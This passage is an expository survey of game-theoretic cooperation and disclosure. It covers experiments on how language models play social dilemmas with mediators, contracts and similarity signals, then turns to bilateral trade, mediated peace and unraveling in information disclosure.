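- **Contract.** The models proposed and voted on payments between players that depended on their actions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, a lone defector might have to pay the cooperator 2. This changes the payoffs from 3 and 0 to 1 and 2, which makes cooperation dominant.

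The scores below put universal defection at 0 and universal cooperation at 1.

| Arrangement | Average welfare | Welfare after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Acting mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Theory gives little reason to expect such large gaps. Tewolde and colleagues proved that full cooperation can be an equilibrium under any of these arrangements if reputations include the fuller record and future rounds are likely enough. Universal defection is also an equilibrium in every case.

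The differences came from how the models played. In two of the games with reputations, every model except the Gemini pair defected in 50 to 100 per cent of first rounds, before any player had a record. The models also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. Mediators worked well for the stronger models, whose averages ranged from 0.76 to 0.87, but GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate and averaged 0.24 and 0.58. The mediators were mostly sound, since delegating was a Nash equilibrium under 80 to 89 per cent of the proposed rules in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Trust Game. Contracts were easier for the weaker models to use, because a good contract makes cooperation the obvious choice.

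The last column of the table shows what would happen if users moved to whichever models earned more. Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of the six models and, over 1,000 steps, increased the shares of those with higher payoffs. Without any arrangement, this removed the more cooperative models, such as GPT-4o, and welfare fell from 0.07 to 0.02. With repetition, mediators or contracts, it removed models that handled the arrangement badly, and welfare rose to nearly 1.

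The calculation only reweighted the results of games between six existing models, none of which learned anything during the process, so it cannot rule out that someone could train a new model to exploit the cooperative ones.

The overall averages are based on more than 50,000 decisions, but each combination of models, game and arrangement ran only three times. Tewolde and colleagues therefore rely on the averages and do not treat individual match-ups as statistically reliable. A larger limitation is that the models were told to maximise points, so the payoff table fully specifies each model's goal. An agent working for a real user may have vaguer goals, or may be supposed to care about the other side, and it is hard to know whether that would make cooperation easier or harder.

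They deliberately left out correlated recommendations, non-binding talk, and commitments by one player alone, because defection remains dominant under all three. Some of the cooperative actions in the Trust Game and the Traveler's Dilemma are not dominated at the outset, but the obedience inequalities still rule them out. The omission is reasonable for these four games, but it leaves open whether language models would obey private recommendations in Chicken, where recommendations can help.

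### Telling models how similar they are

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tried a different kind of signal. Before a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, they told each of nine models that the other agent's decision-making was a certain percentage similar to its own, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10.

Six of the models always defected at a score of 0 and always cooperated at 100, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60 and 80. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, and GPT-4o mixed its actions throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70 per cent when the score was 80, then fell back to zero. Kundu and colleagues took only ten samples for each score, so a rate of 70 per cent has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. The change from no cooperation to full cooperation is much too large to be sampling noise, but the exact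 score at which each model switched is uncertain.

This cooperation is not a correlated equilibrium, because the obedience inequality compares a player's options with the other player's action held fixed, and defection is then dominant. The cooperating models often reasoned differently, taking a score of 60 per cent, for example, to mean that the other agent would match their choice with probability 0.6 and otherwise defect. On this reading, cooperating yields 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 on average, while defecting yields 1.

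This reasoning treats one's own choice as evidence about what the other player will do, an approach philosophers call evidential decision theory. Causal decision theory counts only the effects of a choice. Since cooperating does not cause the other agent to cooperate, a causal decision theorist defects even against a near-perfect copy. GPT-5.4 mini tended to reason like a causal decision theorist.

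Kundu and colleagues turned the evidential calculation into a similarity equilibrium. Suppose that two players in a symmetric game both use the strategy $s$, and let $b$ be the probability that if one of them switches, the other makes the same switch. The strategy is a similarity equilibrium if

$$u(s,s) \ge b\,u(s',s') + (1-b)\,u(s',s)$$

for every alternative $s'$, where $u$ is the payoff of the player considering the switch and the first strategy listed is that player's own. When $b = 0$, this is the condition for a Nash equilibrium. When $b = 1$, the players must use whichever shared strategy gives them the most.

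In the Prisoner's Dilemma, switching from mutual cooperation to defection yields $b + 3(1-b) = 3 - 2b$, which is no more than the 2 from continuing to cooperate if $b$ is at least 1/2. Mutual defection is stable only if $b$ is at most 1/2. The same threshold applies to mutual cooperation in the version of Chicken used for the signals above. If both drivers accept evidential reasoning, each can then get 2, compared with 5/3 from the best private signal.

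A similarity equilibrium does not always exist. With prices from 2 to 5 dollars, the Traveler's Dilemma has none when $b$ is between 0.4 and 0.5. In Wolfgang Spohn's related dependency equilibrium (2007), each action that a player might take maximises that player's expected payoff conditional on taking that action.

Kundu and colleagues offer their concept as a description of how models behave, and leave open whether a rational agent should reason this way. The description fits fairly well. When they raised the payoff of mutual cooperation to 5 and then to 10, and adjusted the temptation to defect accordingly, the predicted threshold fell from 50 to 20 and then 10 per cent. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma began to cooperate almost fully at scores between 10 and 30 per cent.

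The wording of the prompt also affected cooperation, although the equilibrium gives no reason for this. When the prompt described the same scores as differences instead of similarities, Gemma cooperated only when the difference was 0 per cent, and Claude stopped cooperating altogether.

A more serious problem is that some models cooperated in response to meaningless scores. Kundu and colleagues told the models that some scores came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Of the five models in this test, only DeepSeek and Gemma treated these scores as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100, DeepSeek about 25 per cent of the time and Gemma about 67 per cent. In the original test, Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated after learning only that a score existed but was unavailable. A similarity score justifies cooperation only if it helps to predict the other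 player's action. An opponent who can supply the score can exploit a model that cooperates whenever the number is high.

Scores based on real behaviour had very different effects depending on which questions were used. Kundu and colleagues measured how often pairs of models gave the same answers to standard sets of questions, then told both models the score before they played. Mutual defection gave a payoff of 1 and mutual cooperation gave 2. The average payoff was 1.73 when the score came from questions about moral dilemmas, but only 1.02 when it came from a difficult academic exam on which the models often disagreed. When the models instead judged their similarity from each other's answers and explanations, the average payoff was between 1.55 and 1.73 for every set of questions, including the exam.

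On CoopEval's scale, 1.73 corresponds to 0.73, slightly above the 0.70 for acting mediators. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models. CoopEval's figure is also an average over four games, of which the Prisoner's Dilemma was the easiest for the models.

### Copies that need to act differently

Similarity is less useful when the players have to do different things. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 language models that they were playing a single round against a copy of themselves, without communication. They scored the results from −1 for the lowest total payoff in the table to 1 for the highest, with 0 for the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium.

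In the Prisoner's Dilemma, most of the models scored between 0.2 and 0.65, so knowing that they faced a copy seems to have helped. Chicken was harder, and most of the 11 smaller, downloadable models scored close to 0, though individual scores ranged from −0.21 to 0.76. In games where both players gain only by choosing different actions, several of the smaller models scored below −0.5. Sinishaw and colleagues explain that two copies with the same information tend to make the same choice, which helps them match but makes it harder for them to take different roles.

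A coin toss or a mediator solves this problem by distinguishing the copies. The two larger models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did well without either. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in Chicken and in the games that required different actions. Sinishaw and colleagues say the players had no label that could break the tie, but they also describe querying the two copies as Player 1 and Player 2. If the models could see those names, a convention such as "Player 1 takes the first option" would have worked as a public signal.

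## A buyer and a seller who can only report their values

When the right outcome depends on something that only one player knows, a mediator has to ask for it, and the player may lie. In a communication equilibrium, each player privately reports their private information, called their type, to the mediator, who then privately recommends an action to each player. No player can gain by lying, disobeying or both. Myerson treated the single-stage case in 1982, and Myerson (1986), in *Multistage Games with Communication*, and Forges (1986), in *An Approach to Communication Equilibria*, developed the idea for games with several stages. The mediator cannot verify the reports, and the problem would be different if players could prove their types.

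### Honesty and obedience

Let $\mu(a \mid t)$ be the probability that the mediator recommends the actions $a$ after hearing the reports $t$. The rule $\mu$ is a communication equilibrium if

$$\sum_{t_{-i}} p(t_{-i}\mid t_i)\sum_a \mu(a\mid t_i,t_{-i})\,u_i(a;t)\;\ge\;\sum_{t_{-i}} p(t_{-i}\mid t_i)\sum_a \mu(a\mid t_i',t_{-i})\,u_i\big(\delta(a_i),a_{-i};t\big)$$

for every player $i$, every true type $t_i$, every false report $t_i'$ and every plan $\delta$ for replacing recommended actions with others. The left side is the expected payoff from honesty and obedience. The right side is the payoff from reporting $t_i'$ and then playing $\delta(a_i)$ whenever the mediator recommends $a_i$. If each player has only one type, nobody has anything to report and only the obedience inequality remains. Communication equilibrium is therefore a generalisation of Aumann's correlated equilibrium, as Myerson,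 in *Bayesian equilibrium and incentive-compatibility*, points out.

An arrangement is incentive compatible if no player gains by misreporting their type. This condition can make a mediator useless. In the hiring game, suppose the mediator recommends hiring with probability $x$ after the worker reports "able" and with probability $y$ after "less able". The job is worth 2 to either type, so both types will make whichever report gives them the better chance of being hired. Both will report honestly only if $x = y$, but then the recommendation carries no information about ability, and a firm that would not have hired the worker without the mediator still won't.

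Asking players to report their values works better when some types would lose more than others from a missed sale. A seller who has little use for an object loses more than one who would happily keep it, so a mediator can discourage sellers from exaggerating their value by making a sale less likely when they report a high one.

### Why it is enough to study honest reports

Adding rounds of offers and counter-offers cannot overcome such limits, because of the revelation principle: whatever players achieve in an equilibrium of any procedure, they can also achieve by reporting honestly to a mediator and following its recommendations. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, proves this by constructing the mediator. The mediator collects honest reports, works out what players of those types would have said in the original procedure, runs the procedure on those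 statements, and recommends the actions that the players would then have taken. If a player could gain by lying to this mediator, that player could also have gained by changing strategy in the original procedure, which is impossible because the original strategies were in equilibrium.

In Myerson's example, an object is worth either 0 or 80 dollars to its owner and either 20 or 100 to a possible buyer, with all four combinations equally likely. Suppose a mediator asks both for their values and, if the buyer's is higher, proposes the price halfway between them. If the buyer is honest, a seller who values the object at 0 makes an average of 30 dollars by reporting truthfully, since the price is equally likely to be 10 or 50. By claiming 80, the seller makes an average of 45, since the object sells for 90 half the time and otherwise doesn't sell.

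In one equilibrium of this procedure, the seller always claims 80 and the buyer reports honestly. The object then sells for 90 dollars if the buyer values it at 100, and otherwise the seller keeps it. A mediator could get the same result by ignoring the seller's report and proposing a price of 90 dollars whenever the buyer reports 100. Neither the buyer nor the seller would then have any reason to lie, because the mediator already acts as if the seller had claimed 80.

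To find the best result any procedure can achieve, one therefore needs to search only the incentive-compatible rules. Here the best rule still misses some worthwhile sales. If the seller reports 0 and the buyer 100, they trade at $50. If only one of them reports the value that makes a deal easy (0 for the seller, 100 for the buyer), they trade with probability 5/6, at a price that leaves the other trader with no profit. The 1/6 chance of no trade is just enough to deter lying, but only if the reports stay confidential. A seller with a value of 0 who knew the buyer had reported 100 would claim 80, expecting about $67 (5/6 × 80) instead of $50.

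The principle also assumes that only one party designs the rules. *Keeping the Agents in the Dark* (Attar, Campioni and colleagues, 2025) finds that when several designers compete, each can gain by telling different players different things about how its procedure works. The usual class of honest mechanisms then misses some equilibria, so the paper derives a new revelation principle.

### Values anywhere between 0 and 1

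Now let the seller's value $s$ and the buyer's value $b$ be independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The buyer's value is higher half the time, and the average difference in those cases is 1/3, so trading in all of them would yield expected gains of 1/6.

Suppose again that they report their values and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's report is higher. A seller who exaggerates slightly raises the price of every sale that still goes through. The seller loses only sales at a price barely above $s$, which would have earned almost nothing. The buyer has the same reason to understate. If the buyer is honest, a seller with $s = 0$ earns 1/4 on average by reporting honestly and 1/3 by reporting a value of 1/3.

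Larger exaggerations lose more valuable sales, so each side shades its report only so far. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, cite an equilibrium that Chatterjee and Samuelson had found, in which the seller reports $\tfrac23 s + \tfrac14$ and the buyer reports $\tfrac23 b + \tfrac1{12}$. They trade if

$$\tfrac23 b + \tfrac1{12} \ge \tfrac23 s + \tfrac14, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad b - s \ge \tfrac14.$$

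Since the gap $d = b - s$ has density $1 - d$ for positive $d$, the expected gains are

$$\int_{1/4}^{1} d\,(1-d)\,\mathrm{d}d = \frac{9}{64},$$

or about 84 per cent of 1/6. The traders miss 44 per cent of the worthwhile deals, but these are the ones with the least to gain.

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other procedure does better. A seller with value $s$ can always imitate one whose value is slightly higher, and would make the difference as extra profit on every sale. To keep sellers honest, their expected profit must therefore rise, as their value falls, at a rate equal to their chance of selling. If trade were efficient, a seller with value $t$ would sell with probability $1 - t$, so a seller with value $s$ would have to expect at least

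$$\int_s^1 (1-t)\,\mathrm{d}t = \frac{(1-s)^2}{2}.$$

This averages 1/6 over all possible sellers, and the same reasoning gives another 1/6 for buyers. Getting both to report honestly would thus require 1/3 in total. Trade creates only 1/6, so an outsider would have to pay the other 1/6.

The cut-off of 1/4 comes from the same accounts. In this example, a deal with gap $d$ adds $d$ to the gains and $1 - d$ to the profits the traders must receive to report honestly. The two totals balance when the average gap among completed deals is 1/2. If all worthwhile deals went ahead, the average would be only 1/3. Dropping those with the smallest gaps raises it, and it reaches 1/2 when the cut-off is 1/4. The surplus from deals with gaps above 1/2 then covers the shortfall from those between 1/4 and 1/2. A profit-seeking broker who controlled the trade would set the cut-off at 1/2, allowing only deals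 whose gains cover the profits they require.

A much simpler arrangement, in which nobody has to report anything, does nearly as well. If the price is always 1/2 and either side can refuse, they trade when $s < 1/2 < b$, which yields an expected gain of 1/8, or 75 per cent of what is possible. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) showed more generally that some fixed price captures at least half of the possible gains when the seller's median value is below the buyer's.

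### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

The impossibility of efficient trade holds well beyond this example. Myerson and Satterthwaite assume that:

- the two values are independent, and each can fall anywhere in some interval, with positive density throughout
- the two intervals overlap, so that nobody knows in advance who values the object more
- both traders are risk-neutral, and an extra dollar is worth the same to them whether or not they have the object
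- each trader knows their own value before deciding whether to take part, and takes part only if they expect not to lose
- no outsider adds money.

Under these conditions, no procedure has an equilibrium in which the object goes to the buyer exactly when the buyer values it more.

Each condition matters. If the seller's value can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's only 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade, though this stops working once every value in between has even a small probability. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet had shown that traders who must take part whatever their value can also reach efficiency without a subsidy, but some would expect to lose. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia (2014) dropped the assumption about money and found that efficient trade is possible if people want the object more as they grow richer and their preferences do not depend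 too strongly on what they privately know.

Who owns the object at the start can matter too. In Myerson's example, if the person with a value of 20 or 100 owned it and the other person valued it at 0 or 80, a fixed price of 50 would always leave it with whoever values it more.

Still, the theorem covers most ordinary haggling, because each person usually knows only that the other's value lies somewhere in a range, and either can usually walk away.

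### A mediator that passes on less than it knows

A mediator between two states cannot force either to accept a settlement. In *Mediation and Peace*, Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015) asked what such a mediator can contribute with no money, no army and no information except what the two sides tell it. The question has some practical importance, since they report that mediators took part in 46 per cent of international crises between 1990 and 2001.

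In their model, two sides dispute a prize worth 1, which war would shrink to $\theta$. Each side is strong with probability $q$ and otherwise weak, and only that side knows its own strength. In a war, evenly matched sides each expect half of what is left, and a strong side facing a weak one expects a share $p$ of it. War follows unless both sides accept a settlement.

Casella and colleagues used a version that is easy to calculate, with a prize of 100, $\theta = 0.7$, $p = 1$ and $q = 1/2$. A strong side gets 70 from fighting a weak one, which gets nothing, and two sides of equal strength get 35 each if they fight. A strong side that knows nothing about its opponent expects 52.5 from war, so it will refuse an equal split. If the sides exchange no information, the best proposal keeps the peace only half the time.

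The two sides could do better by telling each other their strength. But a strong side that knows its opponent is weak will accept no less than 70, which tempts weak sides to claim to be strong. To deter this, war must follow 80 per cent of the time when both claim to be strong. Across all cases, peace then holds with probability 0.8.

A mediator that hears the claims in private can use these rules instead:

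| Reports | Mediator's response |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Propose 50–50 |
| One strong, one weak | Propose 70–30 in favour of the strong side with probability 5/8, otherwise 50–50 |
| Both strong | Propose 50–50 with probability 1/2, otherwise withdraw, and war follows |

A strong side that receives a 50–50 proposal cannot tell which kind of opponent it faces. The odds are 4 to 3 that the opponent is strong, so fighting would yield an average of 4/7 × 35 + 3/7 × 70 = 50, and the strong side has no reason to refuse. Against a weak opponent, the strong side now averages 62.5 instead of 70. A weak side therefore gains less by claiming to be strong, and the mediator needs less war to deter the lie. A weak side expects 43.75 whether it lies or not. War breaks out only when both sides are strong and the mediator withdraws, so peace holds with probability 7/8.

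The private signal in Chicken relied on the same kind of ignorance.

An arbitrator with the power to enforce its decisions would award 62.5 to the strong side and 37.5 to the weak one, but it would keep the peace only as often as the mediator does. Hörner and colleagues proved that this holds throughout their model.

### When the mediator beats direct talk

Whether the mediator improves on direct talk depends on two numbers:

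$$\lambda = \frac{q}{1-q}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{p\theta - 1/2}{1/2 - \theta/2}.$$

The odds that a side is strong are $\lambda$. The ratio $\gamma$ is what a strong side gains by fighting a weak opponent instead of splitting equally, divided by what it loses by fighting a strong one. If $\lambda \ge \gamma$, an equal split always prevents fighting, so nobody needs a mediator. If $\lambda < \gamma$, the mediator does strictly better than direct talk when either $\gamma < 1$ or $\lambda > \gamma/2$.

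In the example, $\gamma = 4/3$ and $\lambda = 1$, so the mediator helps. If only a third of sides were strong, $\lambda$ would fall to 1/2, below $\gamma/2$, and peace would hold with probability 0.78 with or without the mediator. Strong sides would be so likely to face a weak opponent that the best rule would never offer them an equal split, so the mediator would have nothing to conceal.

When $\gamma < 1$, a strong side may prefer to pose as weak, learn that its opponent is weak, and attack. The mediator prevents this by sometimes proposing an unequal split to two weak sides, so a side that reports weakness cannot be sure whether its opponent is weak or strong.

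These conditions apply when the mediator is compared with a simple form of direct talk, in which both sides speak once, at the same time, and can use a public random draw. The mediator kept its advantage in the richer conversations that Hörner and colleagues tried, but they have no proof for every possible conversation. The advantage would disappear with four or more participants, because Forges (1990), *Universal Mechanisms*, shows that they can do without a mediator.

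Whether a mediator helps also depends on the kind of secret each side has. Fey and Ramsay found no advantage for mediators in a similar model where each side's secret was its own cost of war, which affects only its own payoff.

A more practical difficulty is that the mediator must be willing to stop mediating between two strong sides, even though an equal split would satisfy both. A mediator that always kept trying for peace would give weak sides no reason to be honest, and Hörner and colleagues conclude that it would do no better than direct talk.

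The rule also leaves no margin for error. When everyone is honest, a strong player is indifferent between accepting a 50–50 proposal and fighting. If even a few weak players lie, the opponent is more likely to be weak, and fighting becomes the better choice. This helps to explain why mediation brought more honesty but no more peace in the experiment by Casella and colleagues, where strong players who had reported honestly refused more than a third of these proposals. A rule that concealed nothing would yield only 0.8 in theory, but it might work better in practice because a little lying would not give strong players a reason to refuse.

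### A mediator that already knows

Bergemann and Morris studied what happens if the sender of the signals already knows the players' types. The result, which they call a Bayes correlated equilibrium, keeps the obedience condition but drops the honesty condition. In the dispute, such a mediator could propose 70–30 to unequal opponents and 50–50 to equal ones, and both sides would always accept. In the trading example, it could propose the midpoint price whenever $b > s$ and achieve the full gains of 1/6. It could even make hiring work in the hiring game by recommending only able workers. The wars and missed sales under the best incentive-compatible rules therefore occur because the mediator has to rely on the players to report their types.

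Few real mediators know this much, but Forges and Ray explain that the mediator need not exist. Its knowledge can represent any extra information the players might have, from whatever source. For example, an analyst who doesn't know what two governments have learned from their spies can use Bayes correlated equilibrium to work out everything they might do in equilibrium.

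## A country that can prove its strength but has a weak point

A mediator has to guard against lies only when players cannot prove what they report. Sometimes they can, as when a seller opens the box to show what is inside or a state lets foreign inspectors count its tanks. Cooperation then depends on whether players are willing to disclose. A strong state that could prevent a war by proving its strength may still refuse, because the inspectors would also see its weak point.

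### An offer that risks war

Country 1 offers country 2 a share of a territory worth 1, and country 2 either accepts or goes to war. War costs each side 0.1, and the winner takes the whole territory. Country 2 wins with probability 0.2 if it is weak and 0.6 if it is strong, and only country 2 knows which it is. Their expected payoffs from war are:

| | Country 1 | Country 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 2 is weak** | 0.7 | 0.1 |
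| **Country 2 is strong** | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Country 2 accepts any share at least as large as its payoff from war, so country 1 has only two sensible offers. An offer of 0.5 satisfies both types, and an offer of 0.1 satisfies only a weak country. Anything in between gives a weak country more than it needs and still fails to satisfy a strong one. If country 2 is strong with probability $q$, the low offer gives country 1

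$$0.9(1-q) + 0.3q = 0.9 - 0.6q$$

on average, while the high offer gives it 0.5 for certain. The low offer is better whenever $q$ is below 2/3. Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, give the general threshold as

$$\frac{p_S - p_W}{p_S - p_W + c_1 + c_2},$$

where $p_S$ and $p_W$ are the chances that a strong and a weak country 2 would win, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the costs of war. The more war costs, the lower the threshold, and the sooner country 1 plays safe.

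If $q = 0.2$, the low offer gives country 1 an average of 0.78, and war breaks out one time in five. Each war destroys 0.2, although both sides would have preferred any split that gave the strong country between 0.5 and 0.7.

Slantchev and Tarar use the model to defend an old explanation of war, which is that countries fight when both expect to do well. They call country 1 optimistic if it thinks the probability that country 2 is strong is below the threshold, and country 2 optimistic if it is strong. In the model, war breaks out exactly when both are optimistic. Fey and Ramsay had argued that mutual optimism cannot cause war between rational states. Slantchev and Tarar reply that this conclusion comes from models in which one side can impose peace on an opponent that would rather fight. Their reply is convincing here, because a strong country is free to reject 0.1 and fight for 0.5.

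A strong country would not benefit from merely announcing its strength, because a weak country would make the same claim to get 0.5 instead of 0.1.

### How silence becomes bad news

Now suppose that country 2 can invite inspectors who measure its strength accurately. A strong country that does so receives an offer of 0.5 and accepts it. This is no better for it than war, because country 1 offers only the minimum the strong country will accept. But if country 1 adds even 0.01 to secure agreement, the strong country prefers to disclose. Country 1 gains much more, since its payoff against a strong opponent rises from 0.3 to 0.5 and its overall average from 0.78 to 0.82, leaving aside the extra 0.01.

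Disclosure can spread in the same way through any number of types. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained the idea with boxes of apples. Suppose a box holds 10, 20, 30 or 40 apples with equal probability, and buyers pay a dollar for every apple they expect to find. Each seller knows the number and can prove it at no cost.

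1. If no seller disclosed the number, buyers would pay 25 dollars for any box. Sellers with 30 or 40 apples would do better to prove it.
2. Once they do, buyers know that a silent seller has 10 or 20 apples, and they pay 15 dollars. A seller with 20 apples now does better to prove it.
3. Only sellers with 10 apples are left, so buyers pay 10 dollars for a box from a silent seller.

Vague statements do not stop this process, which is called unraveling. In Grossman's example, buyers who hear "at least six apples" conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". Buyers assume the worst that is consistent with what they have heard. Milgrom (1981) calls this "extreme skepticism" in *Good News and Bad News*.

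Milgrom gave a more general argument. A salesman has several pieces of data about a product, and he can withhold any of them but cannot alter them. Since he could always reveal everything, he will choose a report that leaves the buyer's estimate at least as high as the full truth would. The buyer's estimates must be right on average, because in equilibrium the buyer knows how the salesman chooses his reports. An overestimate in one case would therefore require an underestimate in another. The salesman never allows an underestimate, so there can be no overestimates either, and the buyer learns everything that matters to the purchase.

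This argument requires the buyer to respond sensibly to every possible report. Otherwise there is another Nash equilibrium, in which the buyer ignores everything the salesman says and the salesman says nothing useful. Milgrom considered this second equilibrium unnatural, since a buyer who heard a precise and relevant fact would want to use it.

He also considered a buyer who has time to hear only a few of the facts. In one equilibrium, the salesman presents the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those presented. The buyer misses some information but is not misled by the salesman's selection.

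If unraveling works, consumer law that punishes lying does not also need to make sellers disclose what they know. Even a seller with no competitors will disclose. Grossman focused on this case because competition gives good sellers an obvious reason to distinguish themselves.

A warranty may serve the same purpose when nobody can check quality directly. Buyers cannot easily judge how well a manufacturer built a car, but they can see whether it breaks down. Grossman showed that buyers who dislike risk will suspect a bad car if the seller offers less than full cover against breakdown.

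### Whether people draw the inference

Unraveling depends on buyers being suspicious enough. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, using a simple game in which senders had private information and receivers had to act on what they were told. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and these expectations were accurate on average. But many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback.

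The senders were therefore right to keep quiet. Suppose that seven in ten apple buyers treat silence as uninformative and pay 25 dollars, while the others correctly infer what it implies. If sellers with 10 and 20 apples stay silent, the sceptical buyers pay 15 dollars and the average price is 22. A seller with 20 apples then has no reason to disclose, so unraveling stops after its first step. The trusting buyers pay 25 dollars for boxes that hold 15 apples on average.

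The need for feedback is a concern in international crises because a government may face a particular opponent only once. It matters less in the territory example. At $q = 0.2$, country 1 makes the low offer to a silent country whether it takes silence as proof of weakness or learns nothing from it. A strong country therefore has the same reason to disclose in both cases, and peace does not depend on country 1 interpreting silence correctly.

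### Doubt, cost and blunt responses

Even rational buyers cannot infer much from silence if the seller may have nothing to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, used this to explain why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would affect the firm's share price but not its future earnings. A manager with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one with no news. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller whose product test is occasionally inconclusive. The seller announces a good result and otherwise stays silent, so buyers cannot tell a bad result from an inconclusive one.

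Suppose that a quarter of the apple sellers have lost count and cannot prove it. Their boxes hold 25 apples on average, which raises the price of a silent seller's box to about 18.60 dollars. Sellers with 20 apples still disclose, but those with 10 stay silent and get almost twice what their apples are worth. If half of the sellers have lost count, silent sellers get about 21.70 dollars, so those with 20 apples stay silent too. Milgrom's argument rules this out by assuming that buyers can detect withholding, so that a seller can in effect prove "I have reported everything I know".

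In the territory dispute, doubt about whether a silent country is strong can either cause a war or protect a weak country. Suppose that one strong country in four cannot prove its strength. At $q = 0.2$, country 1 still makes the low offer to a silent country, and the strong countries without proof fight, so war breaks out one time in twenty. At $q = 0.9$, a silent country is strong with probability 0.69 even if every strong country with proof discloses it. That probability is above 2/3, so country 1 makes the high offer, and a weak country gets 0.5 by staying silent.

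The cost of proof can also stop unraveling, as Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart showed in 1980 and Boyan Jovanovic in 1982. If an apple seller must pay 6 dollars to prove how many apples are in a box, a seller with 20 apples nets 14 dollars, which is less than the 15 dollars buyers pay for a box when sellers with 10 and 20 apples both keep quiet.

The territory dispute is much more sensitive to costs. A strong country gains only the extra 0.01 from an agreement. If the inspection costs it 0.02, it will refuse and go to war, and the two sides together will lose 0.2. Country 1 could solve this by paying for the inspectors, because peace with a strong opponent is worth nearly 0.2 to it.

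Unraveling also requires a receiver who responds to small improvements. Apple buyers pay a little more for every extra apple, but many decisions are less flexible. In *Withholding Verifiable Information*, Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026) study receivers with only a few possible actions. In a simple version of their example, quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and a buyer chooses only whether to buy, which they do only if the expected quality is at least 3/4. Every seller with quality above 1/2 can say "my quality is at least 1/2". The average quality among these sellers is 3/4, so the buyer buys. The best sellers could prove more but would gain nothing, since they already make the sale.

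These sellers make a sale half the time, compared with a quarter under full disclosure. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium, so the theory does not determine how much buyers will learn. With three possible purchases, the groupings can be stranger. In one case, sellers with quality between 1/4 and 5/16 make the same statement as those above 11/16, while most sellers in between make a different one.

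Country 1's response is similarly coarse, because it chooses between only two offers. If it thinks the probability that the other country is strong is above 2/3, it makes the high offer without any proof. Strong countries then gain nothing from an inspection, and if they skip it, weak countries can stay silent and also get 0.5. Country 1 loses some territory as a result, but this does not lead to war.

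### An inspection that reveals too much

In all of these cases, disclosing information can harm the sender only by changing the receiver's opinion, but disclosure often does other harm too. In *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, Dye calls a firm's information proprietary if disclosing it reduces the value of the firm's future cash flows. A firm might want investors to know how profitable a new process will be, but not want competitors to learn how it works. Japan's leaders had the same difficulty before the 1904 war with Russia.

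DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, added this problem to Slantchev and Tarar's model. Country 2 has a weak point in one of two places, and country 1 considers them equally likely. Country 1 can make a sneak attack on either place, whether or not there is a war. If it picks the right one, it gains 0.1 and country 2 loses 0.3. If it picks the wrong one, it loses 0.2. It would lose 0.05 on average by guessing, so it does not try. But inspectors who measure country 2's strength will also find the weak point.

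Suppose that a strong country 2 lets them in. Country 1 offers 0.5, country 2 accepts, and country 1 then attacks the weak point, because it now knows where to strike. The outcomes are:

| | Country 1 | Strong country 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Silence, then war** | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| **Inspection, agreement, then sneak attack** | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| **Agreement without an attack** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

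A strong country does better by staying silent and fighting. A weak country also stays silent, since an inspection would turn its payoff of 0.1 into a loss of 0.2. Country 1 therefore learns nothing from silence, still puts the probability of strength at 0.2, and makes the low offer. War breaks out one time in five, as often as it would if countries could not prove their strength.

Country 1's suspicion cannot force a strong country to disclose here. Even if country 1 took silence as certain proof of weakness, the worst it could do is make the low offer, and a strong country can reject that and get 0.5 from war.

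Better terms would not persuade the strong country to accept inspection either. Country 1 expects 0.3 from fighting a strong opponent, so it will never concede more than 0.7 after the inspection. The attack would reduce the strong country's payoff by 0.3, leaving it with at most 0.4, which is less than it gets from war. If the attack reduced its payoff by only 0.15, a strong country that could bargain for nearly all of the 0.7 would accept inspection despite the attack. The outcome therefore depends on how exposed country 2 is and how the two sides would share the gains from peace.

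The possibility of a sneak attack also harms country 1, even though country 1 never gets to carry one out. If country 1 could not exploit the weak point, strong countries would let its inspectors in, and its average payoff would be 0.82 instead of 0.78. Country 1 would therefore like to promise not to attack, but the promise needs enforcement, because once its inspectors have found the weak point, it gains 0.1 by attacking. The private-information problem is therefore partly a commitment problem, and one solution is for country 2 to disclose only if country 1 has bound itself not to attack.

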